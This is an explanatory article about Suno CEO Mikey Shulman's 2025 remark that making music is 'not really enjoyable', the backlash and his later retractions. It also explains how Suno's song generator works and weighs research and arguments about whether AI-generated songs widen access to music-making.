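# Suno chief Mikey Shulman's remark that making music is "not really enjoyable"

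## What Shulman said, and how the remark travelled

Mikey Shulman is the co-founder and chief executive of Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose software generates complete songs, including vocals, from a written description or from audio the user supplies. In January 2025 he said on a podcast that "it's not really enjoyable to make music now", and that most people dislike most of the time they spend making it. Musicians objected loudly, and Shulman took the wording back within days, but the remark kept circulating.

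Shulman has a Harvard doctorate in physics and did not come from the record industry. According to 20VC's *Mikey Shulman, CEO @Suno* (2025), the podcast's own page for the episode, he was the first machine-learning engineer and then head of machine learning at Kensho Technologies, which S&P Global bought for more than $500 million. The Daily Dot's *CEO of AI music platform claims ‘it’s not enjoyable to make music’* adds a lectureship at MIT's Sloan School of Management and his description of himself on X at the time: "Aspiring mediocre athlete. Former mediocre musician." He spoke about the tedium of practice from experience, having started piano at four and bass guitar in his early teens, and played in rock bands through high school and college.

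Shulman founded Suno in 2022 with Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg. He told an interviewer for the venture firm Sequoia Capital that they first meant to build software to interpret audio, and found out along the way that they could generate it. They released the song generator in December 2023 and a mobile app in July 2024. By the time of the podcast, Shulman had raised over $125 million, and the trade body of the largest record companies had been suing Suno for half a year over the recordings it used to train its models.

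The company has grown a great deal since. Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 3 June 2026 that Suno's latest funding round raised more than $400 million and valued it at $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, reported over 100 million lifetime users, 2 million paying subscribers, $300 million in annual recurring revenue and 7 million new tracks a day. Suno has about 200 employees, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno raises over $400 million, pushing valuation to $5.4 billion*.

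### The remark in its setting

The podcast was 20VC, short for *The Twenty Minute VC*, an interview show about venture capital hosted by Harry Stebbings. The episode came out on 10 January 2025 and ran for over an hour. Going by the topics that 20VC listed, much of the conversation concerned the AI business, including which laboratory would win, whether larger models would keep improving, how Spotify would fare against YouTube and TikTok, and what was happening with the labels' lawsuit. The list includes Shulman's view that taste matters more than skill, but not whether people enjoy playing music. He made the remark while explaining who Suno was for.

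404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don't Like Making Music* printed the remark with the sentences that led up to it. Shulman first said that he and his co-founders hadn't wanted just to make existing musicians ten per cent faster, or their work ten per cent easier. To change how a billion people experience music, he said, "you have to build something for a billion people". First and foremost, that meant "giving everybody the joys of creating music", which he described as a big change from the present. "It's not really enjoyable to make music now", he said, because it takes a lot of time and practice and you have to get "really good at an instrument" or at production software. He guessed that "the majority of people don't enjoy the majority of the time" they spend on it.

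The opening of the remark is odd because Shulman had just promised everybody the joys of creating music, and he can't consistently think there are none. The word "now" is important here. Shulman most likely thought that the joys were real, but that the usual way to reach them was long and dull and Suno would shorten it. That is a sales pitch, and it depends on there being something wrong with the way things are. Most people who saw the line online saw it without the mention of "joys".

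The remark contains three claims of very different strength. The first is that making music isn't enjoyable now. Stated without exceptions, this is false, since plenty of people enjoy it, including Shulman. The second, offered as the reason, is that music takes time, practice and skill. Hardly anyone disputed this, but it doesn't establish the first claim, because many things that take time and practice are pleasant, and some people enjoy them for that very reason. The third is that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music.

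This majority claim is the one that evidence could settle, and it is more modest than it sounds. Someone who enjoys 45 per cent of her hours at the piano and finds the rest tedious counts in its favour, even if she has no wish to give up playing. The claim also allows for a large minority who love every minute. Shulman prefaced it with "I think" and cited no survey. He also left unclear whether playing scales or hunting for a software fault counts as "making music", and whether "people" means everyone who has ever tried or only those who still play, both of which matter for any test of the claim.

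Stebbings immediately pushed back by comparing making music to running. According to Whiskey Riff's *It's Not Really Enjoyable To Make Music* (2025), the point was that few runners enjoy lacing up their shoes or the burning in their lungs, yet they say afterwards that they love running. The comparison separates two things that Shulman's remark conflated, momentary enjoyment (how pleasant an activity feels while a person is doing it) and overall value (how worthwhile that person judges it to be). In the Daily Dot's slightly different version, running is unpleasant at first, and people come to love it once they have built up the muscles.

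Shulman answered that most people "drop out of that pursuit because it was hard", and that those who still run are "a highly biased selection of the population". This is a fair reply to the Daily Dot's version, because the enjoyment may well come later, but most people will have quit by then. It doesn't answer the version in Whiskey Riff, since a runner can stick with the sport for decades, dislike most of the minutes and be right to carry on. The answer does help clarify one of the vague points, since it shows that Shulman was counting the people who quit. He needed to include them to support his claim about the majority, because most of those who hated the hours would no longer be among current players.

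### The first backlash

The backlash came from a short clip posted by Mike Patti, which ran from the "billion people" line through to the exchange about running. By Monday 13 January, three days after the episode, the clip had drawn enough anger that Shulman replied. Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised over claims* (2025) collected some of the posts on X with their dates. On the 13th one user told Shulman that nobody could misunderstand "making music" more thoroughly if they tried. On the 14th another suggested that the head of a music AI company might have a financial motive for disparaging music-making, and a third claimed to remember him from junior high as a bad tuba player. By the 15th a user had connected the clip to British politics, accusing the UK government of wanting to hand artists' work to people like Suno's founder.

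The technology press picked up the remark in the same days. At Futurism, Tangermann's *CEO of Song-Generating AI App Says People “Don’t Enjoy” Making Music* credited 404 Media with flagging the podcast. 404 Media's staff returned to the subject in their weekly column, *Behind the Blog*, and discussed what people in the AI industry seem to enjoy. The music press was sarcastic. In MusicRadar's *It’s not really enjoyable to make music now*, Daniel Griffiths granted that everyone has struggled with an instrument or a badly routed studio channel, then likened using Suno to riding a motorbike in a marathon. He also reported Shulman's hope that music would become more like video games. Near the end, he quoted a YouTube commenter who called playing and songwriting "FUN", and not a chore that anyone wanted to "optimise away". Anderton, in *Craig Anderton's Open Channel*, a column for recording engineers,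 drily summed up the remark as the news that "we're not having fun". RouteNote, which distributes musicians' recordings to streaming services, considered Suno a convenience for people who care only about the end product.

Musicians were angry about different things, and some of their replies conflict. The YouTube commenter disputed Shulman's claim, saying that playing is fun. @Dimitri_Lecerf, whom The Daily Dot quoted, came close to accepting the claim but disputed its importance. He had returned, purely out of spite, to a song he had left alone for two weeks, and held that "the struggle to make art is what makes it art". If music is a struggle, Shulman was at least partly right about the time people spend making it. Others wrote instead about money, or about the use of artists' work without permission, a complaint that doesn't depend on Shulman's remark about enjoyment. @TheTumboy objected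 more broadly that every pitch for AI seems to be based on the idea that "we all hate everything we do", hobbies and conversation included.

The most careful of the early replies was the Whiskey Riff article of 14 January, whose writer plays in bars, writes a few songs and occasionally books studio time. It concedes more to Shulman than most. The writer agrees that playing one riff over and over, or singing the last chorus a fifth time, is discouraging, and has no doubt that talented people have given up because they didn't improve fast enough. But the writer rejects the conclusion that the difficulty should be removed. The concession, coming from a critic with first-hand experience, supports the reason Shulman gave for his remark, but it does little to show whether he was right about the majority of people.

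The remark got cruder as it spread. 404 Media's headline left out both of Shulman's "majority" qualifiers and said that people "don't like" making music. By 21 January, Baldin (2025) was claiming in *It’s not really enjoyable to make music now*, an article for the metal site Chaoszine, that Shulman despised making music himself and believed that most people detest it. Shulman had said neither, and eight days earlier he had publicly said something close to the opposite.

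### What he took back

Whiskey Riff reproduced Shulman's four-paragraph post of 13 January 2025 in full. He opened by saying that watching himself on video always makes him cringe, "doubly so when I've expressed an idea badly". He wrote that the quotation made it sound as though he were discouraging people from learning or enjoying music, which he hadn't meant to do. He blamed himself, not Stebbings, whom he called a pro.

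In the second paragraph, Shulman said he had played piano since he was four and bass since he was thirteen, kept both instruments in his office, played "literally every day" and got "immense joy" from it.

In the last two, he tried to explain what he had meant. He wrote that two sorts of people miss out on the joys of making music. Some give up in frustration "before they get good enough to truly enjoy it". Others struggle through to a high level and then stop, because they can't keep up the practice or because it has become stressful. He asked readers how many people they knew who had stopped playing when they left high school. He said he had been referring to this and did not want to belittle practice, which he called valuable for instruments, for tools like Suno and "(apparently)" for talking on podcasts. He added that a huge part of Suno's purpose was to make the joy of music accessible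 to more people.

The post only partly matches what Shulman said on the podcast. He had already mentioned people who give up early, in his answer about runners who drop out. The people who get good and then stop are new, and they fit the original remark badly because they have already done the practice he was complaining about. The podcast claim was also about how most music-making time feels, while the post is about who leaves and why, and doesn't mention a majority. Someone could accept everything in the post and still think the majority claim false, or the other way round.

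He returned to the subject a year later. The Associated Press photographed him with a reporter at Suno's offices on 13 January 2026, a year to the day after his post, and the story appeared on 26 February in, among other places, WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026). It treats the clip as a symbol of the divide between Suno and professional musicians. "Clearly, I wish I had said different words", Shulman told the agency. Producing perfect music takes many repetitions, he explained, and "not all of those minutes are the most enjoyable bits". On the whole music is amazing, and he plays every day for fun. He also said that his years in bands had given him some of the best moments of his life. (The story has him dropping the piano at some point and taking up the bass at twelve, where his post has him playing both daily and starting the bass at thirteen.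 Nothing turns on this.)

Saying that "not all" of the minutes are enjoyable is a much weaker claim than saying that "the majority" are not. Nobody claims that every minute is enjoyable, so even his angriest critics could agree with this version. It also describes different people. The 2025 post was about beginners who gave up and good players who burned out, while this version is about perfectionists recording take after take. Few of the billion people Suno was supposed to be for fit that description.

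The third occasion was a Billboard cover story, most likely from late February or the first half of March 2026. RouteNote's *Maybe making music is "enjoyable" after all* (2026), published on 17 March, calls the interview recent but puts it nearly thirteen months after the remark, which would mean early February. That count is probably wrong. The newsletter AI Musicpreneur places the interview in March, days after Suno disclosed that it had 2 million subscribers, though Music Business Worldwide dates that disclosure to February. Shulman said, "I really wish I had chosen different words", much as he had told the Associated Press, and added a sentence about his respect for music. According to Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*, he said no more about the remark and went on to Suno's plans for a social feed and better ways of discovering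 songs.

Several outlets called one or another of these statements an apology, but Shulman never says sorry in the words they quote. The nearest he comes is "that's my fault", in the 2025 post. He withdrew his phrasing and the suggestion that he wanted to put people off learning. He has in effect abandoned the blanket statement, since it contradicts the claim that music is on the whole amazing. He has kept his reason, and repeated it each time he explained himself. He has neither repeated the majority claim nor called it false. He made milder claims instead, and never offered evidence for the original. He also defended Suno's use of copyrighted recordings, telling Billboard that "what we did is legal".

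Shulman was still making the same pitch when he announced the new funding in June 2026. He wrote in *The Next Chapter for Suno* (Shulman, 2026) that Suno had started from a simple idea, that "more people should get to experience the joy of making music", and that millions were now making music for the first time. This nearly repeats his lead-in from the podcast, without the sentence that got him into trouble.

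### The quote of the day

On 11 July 2026 the technology site TechRadar ran the remark as its quote of the day, part of a series of memorable sayings by well-known people in technology. *'It's not really enjoyable to make music now'* calls the remark a faux pas "with serious ramifications". Shulman had said nothing new on the subject that month. The article gives January 2025 as the date of the podcast, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have mistaken the eighteen-month-old quotation for news.

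The article quotes the remark at length and later includes the phrase about giving everybody the joys of creating music. Its paraphrase is looser, reporting that Shulman said making music "isn't something that most people enjoy doing". This turns a claim about most of the time people spend making music into a claim about the whole activity. The same error appeared in 404 Media's headline a year and a half earlier.

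TechRadar also gets the chronology wrong, writing that the backlash forced Shulman to row back and apologise "a couple of months later". He posted his response on 13 January 2025, three days after the episode, while the clip was still spreading. His later statements, to the Associated Press and Billboard, came more than a year later, in early 2026. He is not known to have said anything about the remark a couple of months after the podcast. The error may come from other descriptions of the Billboard interview. AI Musicpreneur, for one, wrote of an apology in March 2026 "for his January comments", which a reader who missed the change of year could take to mean a gap of two months. The mistake matters because it makes Shulman look as if he stood by the remark until the pressure grew too great, when he had disowned the wording, though not the thought behind it, within three days.

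## How Suno makes a song, and what is left for the user to do

Shulman argues that Suno gives people the joys of creating music without the years of practice. Whether it does largely depends on how much of the creating they still do. Suno's main product is a generative music model, trained on a large collection of recordings, that produces new audio to match the description, lyrics or style words a user types in as a prompt. Some users type one line and keep the result, while others write all the lyrics, add their own vocals and spend hours editing.

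Suno keeps much of its method secret. *Sounds Queer* (Weber and McLeod, 2026), a study of songs from Suno and its competitor Mureka, notes how little outsiders know about the architecture of either. Most of the public detail comes from two long interviews with Shulman. The first was with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in early 2024. The second, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, dates from between March and September 2026.

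### From a prompt to a song

In an interview, Sequoia's Sonya Huang asked Shulman what happens when somebody requests an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. He described three steps. First, a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system used in ChatGPT, writes the lyrics. Its only cue is "road trip", so it has to invent who is travelling, where and why. Shulman said it will "probably get it wrong because you didn't give us enough information", and that the user can then try again.

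Next, the software expands "'90s hip-hop" into a fuller set of genre and style cues, which can include words the user never typed. When Shulman generated a country song for the hosts of Latent Space, one of them noticed the word "upbeat", which nobody had asked for. Finally, an audio model generates the sound from the lyrics and cues.

The audio model produces the rapper's voice and the beat together, as a single sound wave. Suno's engineers deliberately gave it no list of instruments and no musical scale. Western music uses twelve tones, and Shulman told Sequoia Capital that a model built around those twelve would never produce anything else. Suno's users have since made trap with a sitar, and microtonal music, which uses the pitches between the twelve. But Shulman thinks the models are best at country and pop, perhaps because those genres are more formulaic.

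### How a model can predict sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the height of the sound wave at one instant. Suno uses 48,000 samples per second of audio, so a song of three and a half minutes, which Shulman says is about average, has roughly ten million samples, or twice that in stereo. Predicting them one at a time would be very slow, and a single sample carries almost no information about the tune.

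The usual remedy is a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compress sound and restore it. In the codec Weber and McLeod describe, from Google's earlier music generator MusicLM, an encoder converts audio into tokens and a decoder converts them back. Each token is a code from a fixed list that stands for a tiny stretch of sound, much as a language model's tokens stand for words and parts of words. Shulman told Latent Space that Suno's approach was at least similar to the open-source codecs, and wouldn't say much more. The founders first calculated that generating good music would take a couple of orders of magnitude more computing than they could manage. The company became possible because they were able to compress audio far more efficiently than they had expected.

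Once a song is a string of tokens, the model can handle it the way a chatbot handles a sentence. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far, the lyrics and the style cues. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the song ends. This is autoregression. If $c$ stands for the lyrics and cues, and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens, the probability of the whole song is

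$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},c),$$

which is the chance of each token, given everything before it, multiplied together. Since every draw involves chance, the same request can give a different song each time.

The main alternative is diffusion, which starts with random noise for a whole clip and refines it step by step into music. Epidemic Sound's *When music generation models get mixed signals* describes a similar method, in which the model learns a straight path from noise to music. According to Shulman, Suno chose autoregression because it wanted full songs with words, at a time when most systems produced ten or twelve seconds of music. An autoregressive model can keep adding tokens for as long as the song needs. The choice made Suno's songs sound worse. Shulman concedes that every competitor had crisper audio for a long time, and that anybody could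 recognise a Suno song within one second by how bad it sounded. His reasons concern the methods available a few years ago. He doesn't mention the architecture in his announcement of v6, the models Suno released in September 2026, so it may have changed.

Suno also wants to play the beginning of a song while the model is still working on the rest, so the model has to generate tokens at least as fast as the user listens. Shulman told Latent Space that this would probably stop Suno from ever building a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, though he said then that bigger was usually better. By 2026 he was telling Sequoia Capital that music is "really not a scale problem", because it has no right answers for a bigger model to get closer to.

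### Training on users' preferences

Suno judges its songs by its users' taste rather than against right answers. It makes two versions of a song for each request. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), the company then uses "signals" about which version the user preferred (presumably actions like replaying or downloading it). Shulman says that Suno feeds these preferences back into its models by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs with high scores. Users therefore help train Suno when they pick one version over the other.

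The choice between the two songs is mostly about the music. When Weber and McLeod generated 4,800 songs with Suno's V5 model in October 2025, the two songs from each request always had identical lyrics. Preferences in a comparison are also an imperfect guide to what people will like later. Shulman said that the margin by which testers prefer a new model, such as 10 or 15 per cent, doesn't reliably predict how much users will like it after its release.

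Training on people's preferences may also narrow the range of music Suno produces. *I made this (sort of)* (Sturm, 2025) describes an attempt to make Udio, Suno's best-known competitor, sound like a beginner practising the violin. Sturm, a music-technology researcher at KTH in Stockholm, failed and ended up playing the violin himself, without practising, on ten tracks of an album. He found both services apparently unable to generate anything that wasn't practised, polished and produced, and he attributes this to training on professional recordings. He is probably right, though Suno's training to produce the versions people prefer would push in the same direction.

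### What people type

Casini, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues conducted the largest study of how people use these services, *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025). They collected 101,953 songs that users of Suno and Udio published between May and October 2024, 81,434 of them from Suno. The journal version, *Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (2026), counts 60,342 users.

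Their prompts were short, with a median of around 80 characters, not quite twice the length of the road-trip request. Some users typed a list of qualities, such as "modern country, contemporary folk, introspective", and others typed a phrase beginning "A song about". Most combined the two. Many published several attempts at the same song, and Casini and colleagues suspect that unpublished repeat attempts make up most of what people generate.

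The researchers used software to group 42,163 sets of English lyrics by theme. Love was the most common subject overall, but the largest single cluster was 854 worship songs, mainly Christian and Muslim. There were also songs for birthdays and mothers, songs about cats, cheese, rent, Mondays and clean dishes, and a separate cluster about road trips. The software left 25,794 of the lyrics unsorted, so these figures are only a rough guide to how popular each theme was, but many of the songs were clearly for a particular person or occasion.

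Users also filled in a box for musical style. The study found 35,746 different style tags, four-fifths of which appeared only once. The common ones mostly named genres, moods and instruments, and few gave a tempo or key. Within the lyrics, people put instructions in square brackets, called metatags. Most simply marked a verse or chorus. A few users specified chord progressions or exact durations, but long strings of instructions tended to have no effect or be sung as lyrics. Suno blocked the names of real artists in the style box, so some users tried putting them in the brackets instead.

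It is harder to tell how many people wrote their own lyrics. Only about a quarter of the Suno songs (20,589) came with a description from which a language model had written the lyrics. Users probably typed or pasted in the lyrics for most of the rest. That fits Shulman's statement to Latent Space that more than half of Suno's use was in what he called expert mode, where users can supply their own lyrics. But pasted lyrics may have come from another chatbot, and people who publish their songs probably take more trouble over them than people who don't.

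Some of what a user writes in a prompt may not be audible in the music. For *From Prompting to Describing*, Park and Arthur (2026) took 200 of the Udio prompts from this collection and asked people to describe the resulting clips without seeing the prompts. They chose Udio because Suno rewrites prompts so heavily. About 95 per cent of the prompts named a genre, and roughly three-quarters contained some story or scene. Genre words came through best in the listeners' descriptions. English-speaking listeners' descriptions tended to be furthest from prompts that were mostly story because, Park and Arthur argue, a scene or a character may leave no trace in the sound. The clips also lasted only 32 seconds, which gave the lyrics little time to tell a story.

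Weber and McLeod got a similar result from Suno itself. Each of their one-line prompts asked for a song about a certain kind of person in one of ten genres. Changing the kind of person changed the lyrics and, on Suno, often the gender of the singer's voice. The rest of the music depended almost entirely on the genre. A user who types one line therefore chooses the subject and genre, and the software produces the melody, harmony, arrangement and nearly all the words.

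### How much more a user can do

Sturm tried to work out how much of his own AI albums he could call his. He lists four ways of making music with Suno and Udio: prompting, curating, covering or composing, and remixing or sampling. He gives the least credit for prompting, arguing that a person who writes a prompt is no more an author than a restaurant customer is a chef.

Shulman also uses a food comparison, but he likens Suno's users to people who cook at home, who could get a better meal at a restaurant but enjoy making their own. This is his model for what he calls creative entertainment, which means making things with AI for fun rather than to use or sell the result. He told Sequoia Capital that 90 per cent of the people who use Suno on a given day create something, and that they generally don't take it anywhere else. Sturm's comparison is closer for a one-line prompt, because the customer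 names a dish and can send it back but does none of the cooking.

It works less well for people who write their own lyrics, because their words end up in the song. Shulman's favourite example is a poet who used Suno to set a decade of her poems to music under the stage name Xania Monet. She had done a good part of the work before she opened the software. At the other extreme, Sturm made his first album by pasting in his junk mail as lyrics, adding a description of the music and clicking "create".

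Curating means choosing among the outputs, and perhaps extending or adjusting the best of them. Sturm likens it to making a mixtape and thinks "editor" is a fairer title than "author". One of his tracks contains a poem that he neither wrote nor asked for. He found it touching but couldn't take credit for it. Suno now sells a model suited to curating, v6-wild, which gives more varied and surprising results. Shulman (2026) announced it in *Introducing v6* on 9 September, along with v6, which follows instructions closely, and v6-mini, a faster version that is free to everyone. Only paying subscribers can use v6 and v6-wild. Suno trained all three models from scratch, partly on recordings it had licensed, and retired its older models, including all those used in the studies above.

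The new models also make it easier to change part of a song. In his 2024 demonstration, Shulman fixed a badly timed beat drop by deleting a word, adding a bracketed instruction and generating the song again. With v6, a user can ask in plain language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or replace a single word, without changing the rest of the song. The prompt can also include audio, images or video.

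Users who want more control can use Suno Studio, a browser-based digital audio workstation, which is a program for recording, arranging and mixing music. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* describes the original version, in which a user could start from humming, isolate the vocals or replace the snare drum. Phipps (2026), in *Introducing Studio 2.0*, announced a much fuller version on 13 August. It can separate a finished recording into its parts. It also accepts MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play and when, so a user can play a part on a keyboard and have the model generate audio from it. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), dated 8 October, describes new ways to stretch clips to fit the tempo and shape their fades.

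Studio fits poorly with Shulman's remark. One of his reasons for saying that people don't enjoy making music was that they have to get good at production software, and Suno now offers production software to its Premier subscribers. Phipps, its product manager, writes that "Making music demands something from us" and that typing a prompt is no substitute for playing or recording a part. However, a chat assistant in Studio can do some of the work, and nobody has to use Studio.

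Users can also base songs on their own voice or music. *Suno v5.5* (Shulman, 2026) introduced a feature called Voices on 26 March. A subscriber sings or uploads a sample, then speaks a random phrase so that Suno can check that the voice is theirs. The model can then use that voice in new songs, so the result may sound like the user singing a song they never sang. The same release let subscribers tune a model to their own music. *Introducing v5.5* (Suno, 2026) gives the minimum as six tracks, and Suno requires that the user made them elsewhere, so this feature is only for people who already make music.

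The remaining work happens outside the generator. Sturm built one track of his junk-mail album, "Peace is the Way", from pieces of fifteen generated recordings. He thinks that remixing or sampling on this scale can make someone an author, but that cleaning up the sound of a finished track doesn't. He also doesn't think most of his album would have sounded much different if someone else had followed the same recipe. He is more willing to share the credit with people who perform generated music themselves. His example is "Funk and Data in Deutschland", a song that began in Suno and Udio. A group of music-informatics engineers then arranged it and performed it live, which required them to be able to play.

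## The case for Shulman: skill keeps most people out of music

Shulman's defence of Suno doesn't need his claim that most people dislike most of the time they spend making music. The milder version he gave the Associated Press in 2026 will do: perfecting music takes many repetitions, and not every minute of them is pleasant. If most people will never put in those minutes, there is a reasonable argument for software that lets them skip the training. It goes roughly like this:

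1. Nearly everyone has taste in music and would enjoy making some that suited it.
2. Few people can play an instrument or use production software well enough to make a song they would want to hear.
3. Learning takes years, parts of it are tedious, and most people won't spend the time.
4. Suno lets them make such a song without the training.
5. Making a song this way gives them a good part of the pleasure of making music.

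If all of this is true, Suno brings that pleasure to many people who would otherwise have gone without it. The argument doesn't imply that practice is worthless or that people who like it should stop.

Shulman's claim about taste is the easiest to accept. He told Sequoia Capital that everybody has some taste in music, and that people's taste is far more developed in music than in film or literature. He also said that very few of the world's eight billion people make music, but that depends on what counts as making music. Anyone who has sung in church or at a birthday party has done it without training, and Shulman himself cited religious chanting as a model for what he would like to see at concerts. But most people can't produce a whole song, with a band and a decent singer, that sounds like the ones they listen to.

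*Suno*, a statement by the venture firm Union Square Ventures (USV), makes a more careful claim. It credits the company with enabling more non-musicians "to produce finished music" than arguably all earlier technology combined. USV has invested in Suno and gives no figures, so this is an investor's opinion. USV also writes that the distance between the music in someone's head and something they can hear is now "nearly zero". That is true at most for people who hum or play their idea into the software, because someone who types a single line has usually not imagined a melody.

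### Creative entertainment and its comparisons

Shulman calls making things with AI for fun "creative entertainment." He contrasts it with an hour of scrolling through an app, which he says doesn't feel so good afterwards.

The idea also gives him a decent answer to people who call the songs slop. He told Sequoia Capital that he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before, and that they meant a lot to him though 99.999 per cent of the planet would have no interest in them. A critic who calls those songs bad has missed their purpose. He granted on the 20VC podcast that AI might lower the average value of a piece of music while raising the value of music to any given person, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025). Both can happen if millions of songs each matter to one or two people.

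Shulman explains the idea mainly by comparison. His example of home cooking shows that people can value making something they could have bought. But home cooks still chop onions and wash up, and plenty of them like the chopping. Cooking became a popular hobby with most of the work left in, which suggests that being easy to start matters more than being effortless.

Shulman also draws a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes software from plain-language instructions. He says he enjoys building programs that will never have millions of users, and using them afterwards. This is probably his closest comparison to Suno, since in both cases the user describes something and the machine produces it. However, it is one enthusiast's experience, and he ran a machine-learning team before he founded Suno.

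Shulman admits that people in the music industry dislike the comparison with video games. Games, he says, grab your attention and make you use your brain, and "nobody half plays" them the way people half listen to music. Games also earn more than music, and he noted on the podcast that players spend their money happily. However, many games hold people's attention by being hard. Players fail at the same level repeatedly and improve, much as a pianist learns a difficult passage. Suno removes that kind of practice from music-making, though like a game it responds quickly to whatever the user tries.

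Shulman's comparison with laptops answers a different worry, that easy tools will bury good music under bad. He says that when people could first make music on laptops, thirteen-year-olds started making beats in their bedrooms, which led to more bad music but also more great music, new styles and new stars. This is a fair reply about quantity, although a teenager with a laptop couldn't produce a finished song in a minute. It gives less support to his argument about skill. Those teenagers had to get good at production software, which he had described on the podcast as one of two things that make music-making unenjoyable, and many of them evidently enjoyed it enough to carry on.

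### Taste, skill and background music

Shulman also said on the podcast that "increasingly taste is the only thing that matters in art", and that he expected skill to matter a lot less. He saw this as part of a longer change in what young people want to be, from rock stars thirty years ago to DJs and then influencers. Complete Music Update took him to mean that success would come from choosing between AI-generated options, and objected that his plan to open up music seemed to depend on devaluing craft.

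He has since qualified the prediction. Simpson, in *We’re the Ozempic of the music industry*, reports an interview in which the Guardian asked him whether musicians would still need 10,000 hours to master their craft, the figure Malcolm Gladwell popularised in his book *Outliers*. Shulman said they would "certainly" need them to make the best music in the world, though they might be practising different skills. (Simpson prints the majority claim among his answers too. The wording is identical to the podcast's, so it is more likely the old quotation than a new statement.)

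If nearly everyone has taste, it won't separate the best musicians from the rest, as Shulman wants it to, unless some people have much more of it or have trained it for years. The 10,000 hours suggest that he thinks the best musicians will have to train something. But the argument about access requires only that a person have enough taste to hear two versions of a song and know which one she likes.

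Shulman also complained to Yang, who writes the newsletter *Behind the Craft*, that most people listen to music passively. He thinks music is so common that it ends up in the background, and that it has become less social over the past thirty years, though he offers no evidence for the decline. He said on the podcast that most AI video companies had asked to connect their software to Suno's models, and that he always refused because serving as "the background music for your video" doesn't make music more valuable. He also called it "extremely antisocial" for an app to stream endless music that only one listener would like.

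That last remark is a little awkward, since Suno is very good at making songs that only one person would like. Shulman could say that Suno's user, unlike the passive listener to an endless stream, has chosen a subject and probably wants to play the song to somebody. People may well listen closely to songs they helped make, but he gives no reason to think they then listen more closely to other music.

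### Support from outside the company

Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production and engineering at Berklee College of Music in Boston, is one of the few music professionals to make the access argument publicly. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WBUR, that AI allows new kinds of music-making and makes it "more accessible to people who want to make music". He was speaking about AI in general and what it offers "the creative musician", who presumably already has some skill. He was giving his expert judgement, and didn't say how many people the tools had brought into music.

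People who write words but not music benefit most clearly from AI music tools. Shulman says that the poet behind Xania Monet found "an entirely new voice and an entirely new audience" through Suno. Hypebot's guest post *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) tells a similar story about its writer, a lyricist who kept lyrics in a notebook for three decades before AI set them to music. After that long, the lyricist probably wasn't going to learn to do it alone. But Shulman chose a case that went well, and neither story shows how many other people have tried the same thing and been disappointed.

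Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a rapper in Philadelphia, Mississippi, is a less straightforward example. The Associated Press reported that he downloaded Suno in October 2025 and within days had created Solomon Ray, a fictional gospel singer whose songs went on to top Billboard charts. Townsend doesn't sing them, and he uses ChatGPT for the lyrics. Suno gave him a voice he lacked, which he called "immaculate", but he was already a musician, and he markets the songs. He praised Ray for never getting ill and for working faster than he could, which has more to do with productivity than enjoyment.

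The most detailed evidence concerns deaf and hard-of-hearing people, for whom "go away and practise" is often poor advice. In *From Daily Song to Daily Self*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested AI songwriting with such users in Korea. They built a system called SoulNote, whose chatbot asks about the user's day, drafts lyrics from the answers and suggests a style. SoulNote then sends the lyrics and style to Mureka, a competitor of Suno, and plays the finished song with moving visuals that show its rhythm, pitch and words. Four music therapists helped plan the conversations.

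Twelve people used SoulNote at home for three weeks, each completing twelve sessions that averaged 41 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the process at 6.04 and with the songs at 6.07. They rated the effort at only 3.66. One participant, who had never used music to release emotions, was surprised to find the songs comforting. Another began to understand what hearing friends meant when they talked about the feelings in music. But five of the twelve didn't really edit the lyrics, three of them because they were afraid of spoiling the song, and one participant could predict the chatbot's questions after about six sessions and got bored.

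These are high ratings, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI. Choi and colleagues caution against reading the results as proof that SoulNote works better than other kinds of journaling. They recruited people who were already interested in musical self-expression or keeping a journal, paid them about $200 each, and asked them to complete twelve sessions. Everybody finished, but that is weak evidence of whether anyone would have kept going unpaid. All the participants had some hearing with implants or hearing aids and could write Korean comfortably, which leaves out many people who were born deaf or who mainly sign.

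A follow-up study is more informative about Suno, although it was even smaller. Ten new participants spent a week trying four methods: writing a diary and lyrics unaided, talking to the chatbot without any music, generating music from their own prompts, and using the full system. Half of them didn't finish the lyrics when they had to write alone, so for this group the barrier began well before playing an instrument. Generating music from prompts improved their mood far more than writing did (6.13 against 3.40 on the seven-point scale). It was no better for expressing their thoughts and feelings (4.30 against 4.53), and participants often struggled to put what they felt into a prompt. The full system did best on every measure, though only some of the differences were statistically significant.

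Generating from prompts is the method closest to the simplest use of Suno. People seem to have enjoyed hearing music made for them this way, but without much sense that they had expressed anything. They did get that sense from the full system, which first drew out their own stories. The study had ten participants, so this is only suggestive, but it bears on the hardest question for Shulman's argument.

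### Does generating a song count as making one?

Shulman promised people "the joys of creating music", so his argument fails if they enjoy Suno's songs without having created anything. The songwriter Nick Cave thinks they haven't earned the name of songwriter. Varvaris (2026), in *Nick Cave Says AI Song Generators 'Mock Creation Itself'*, quotes him calling the use of platforms like Suno an affront to any songwriter who has struggled and "earned the right to create a song". This objection is partly about who deserves to be called a songwriter. Shulman can agree that Suno's users don't and still argue that they have made something and enjoyed it, as a child can with a sandcastle without being an architect.

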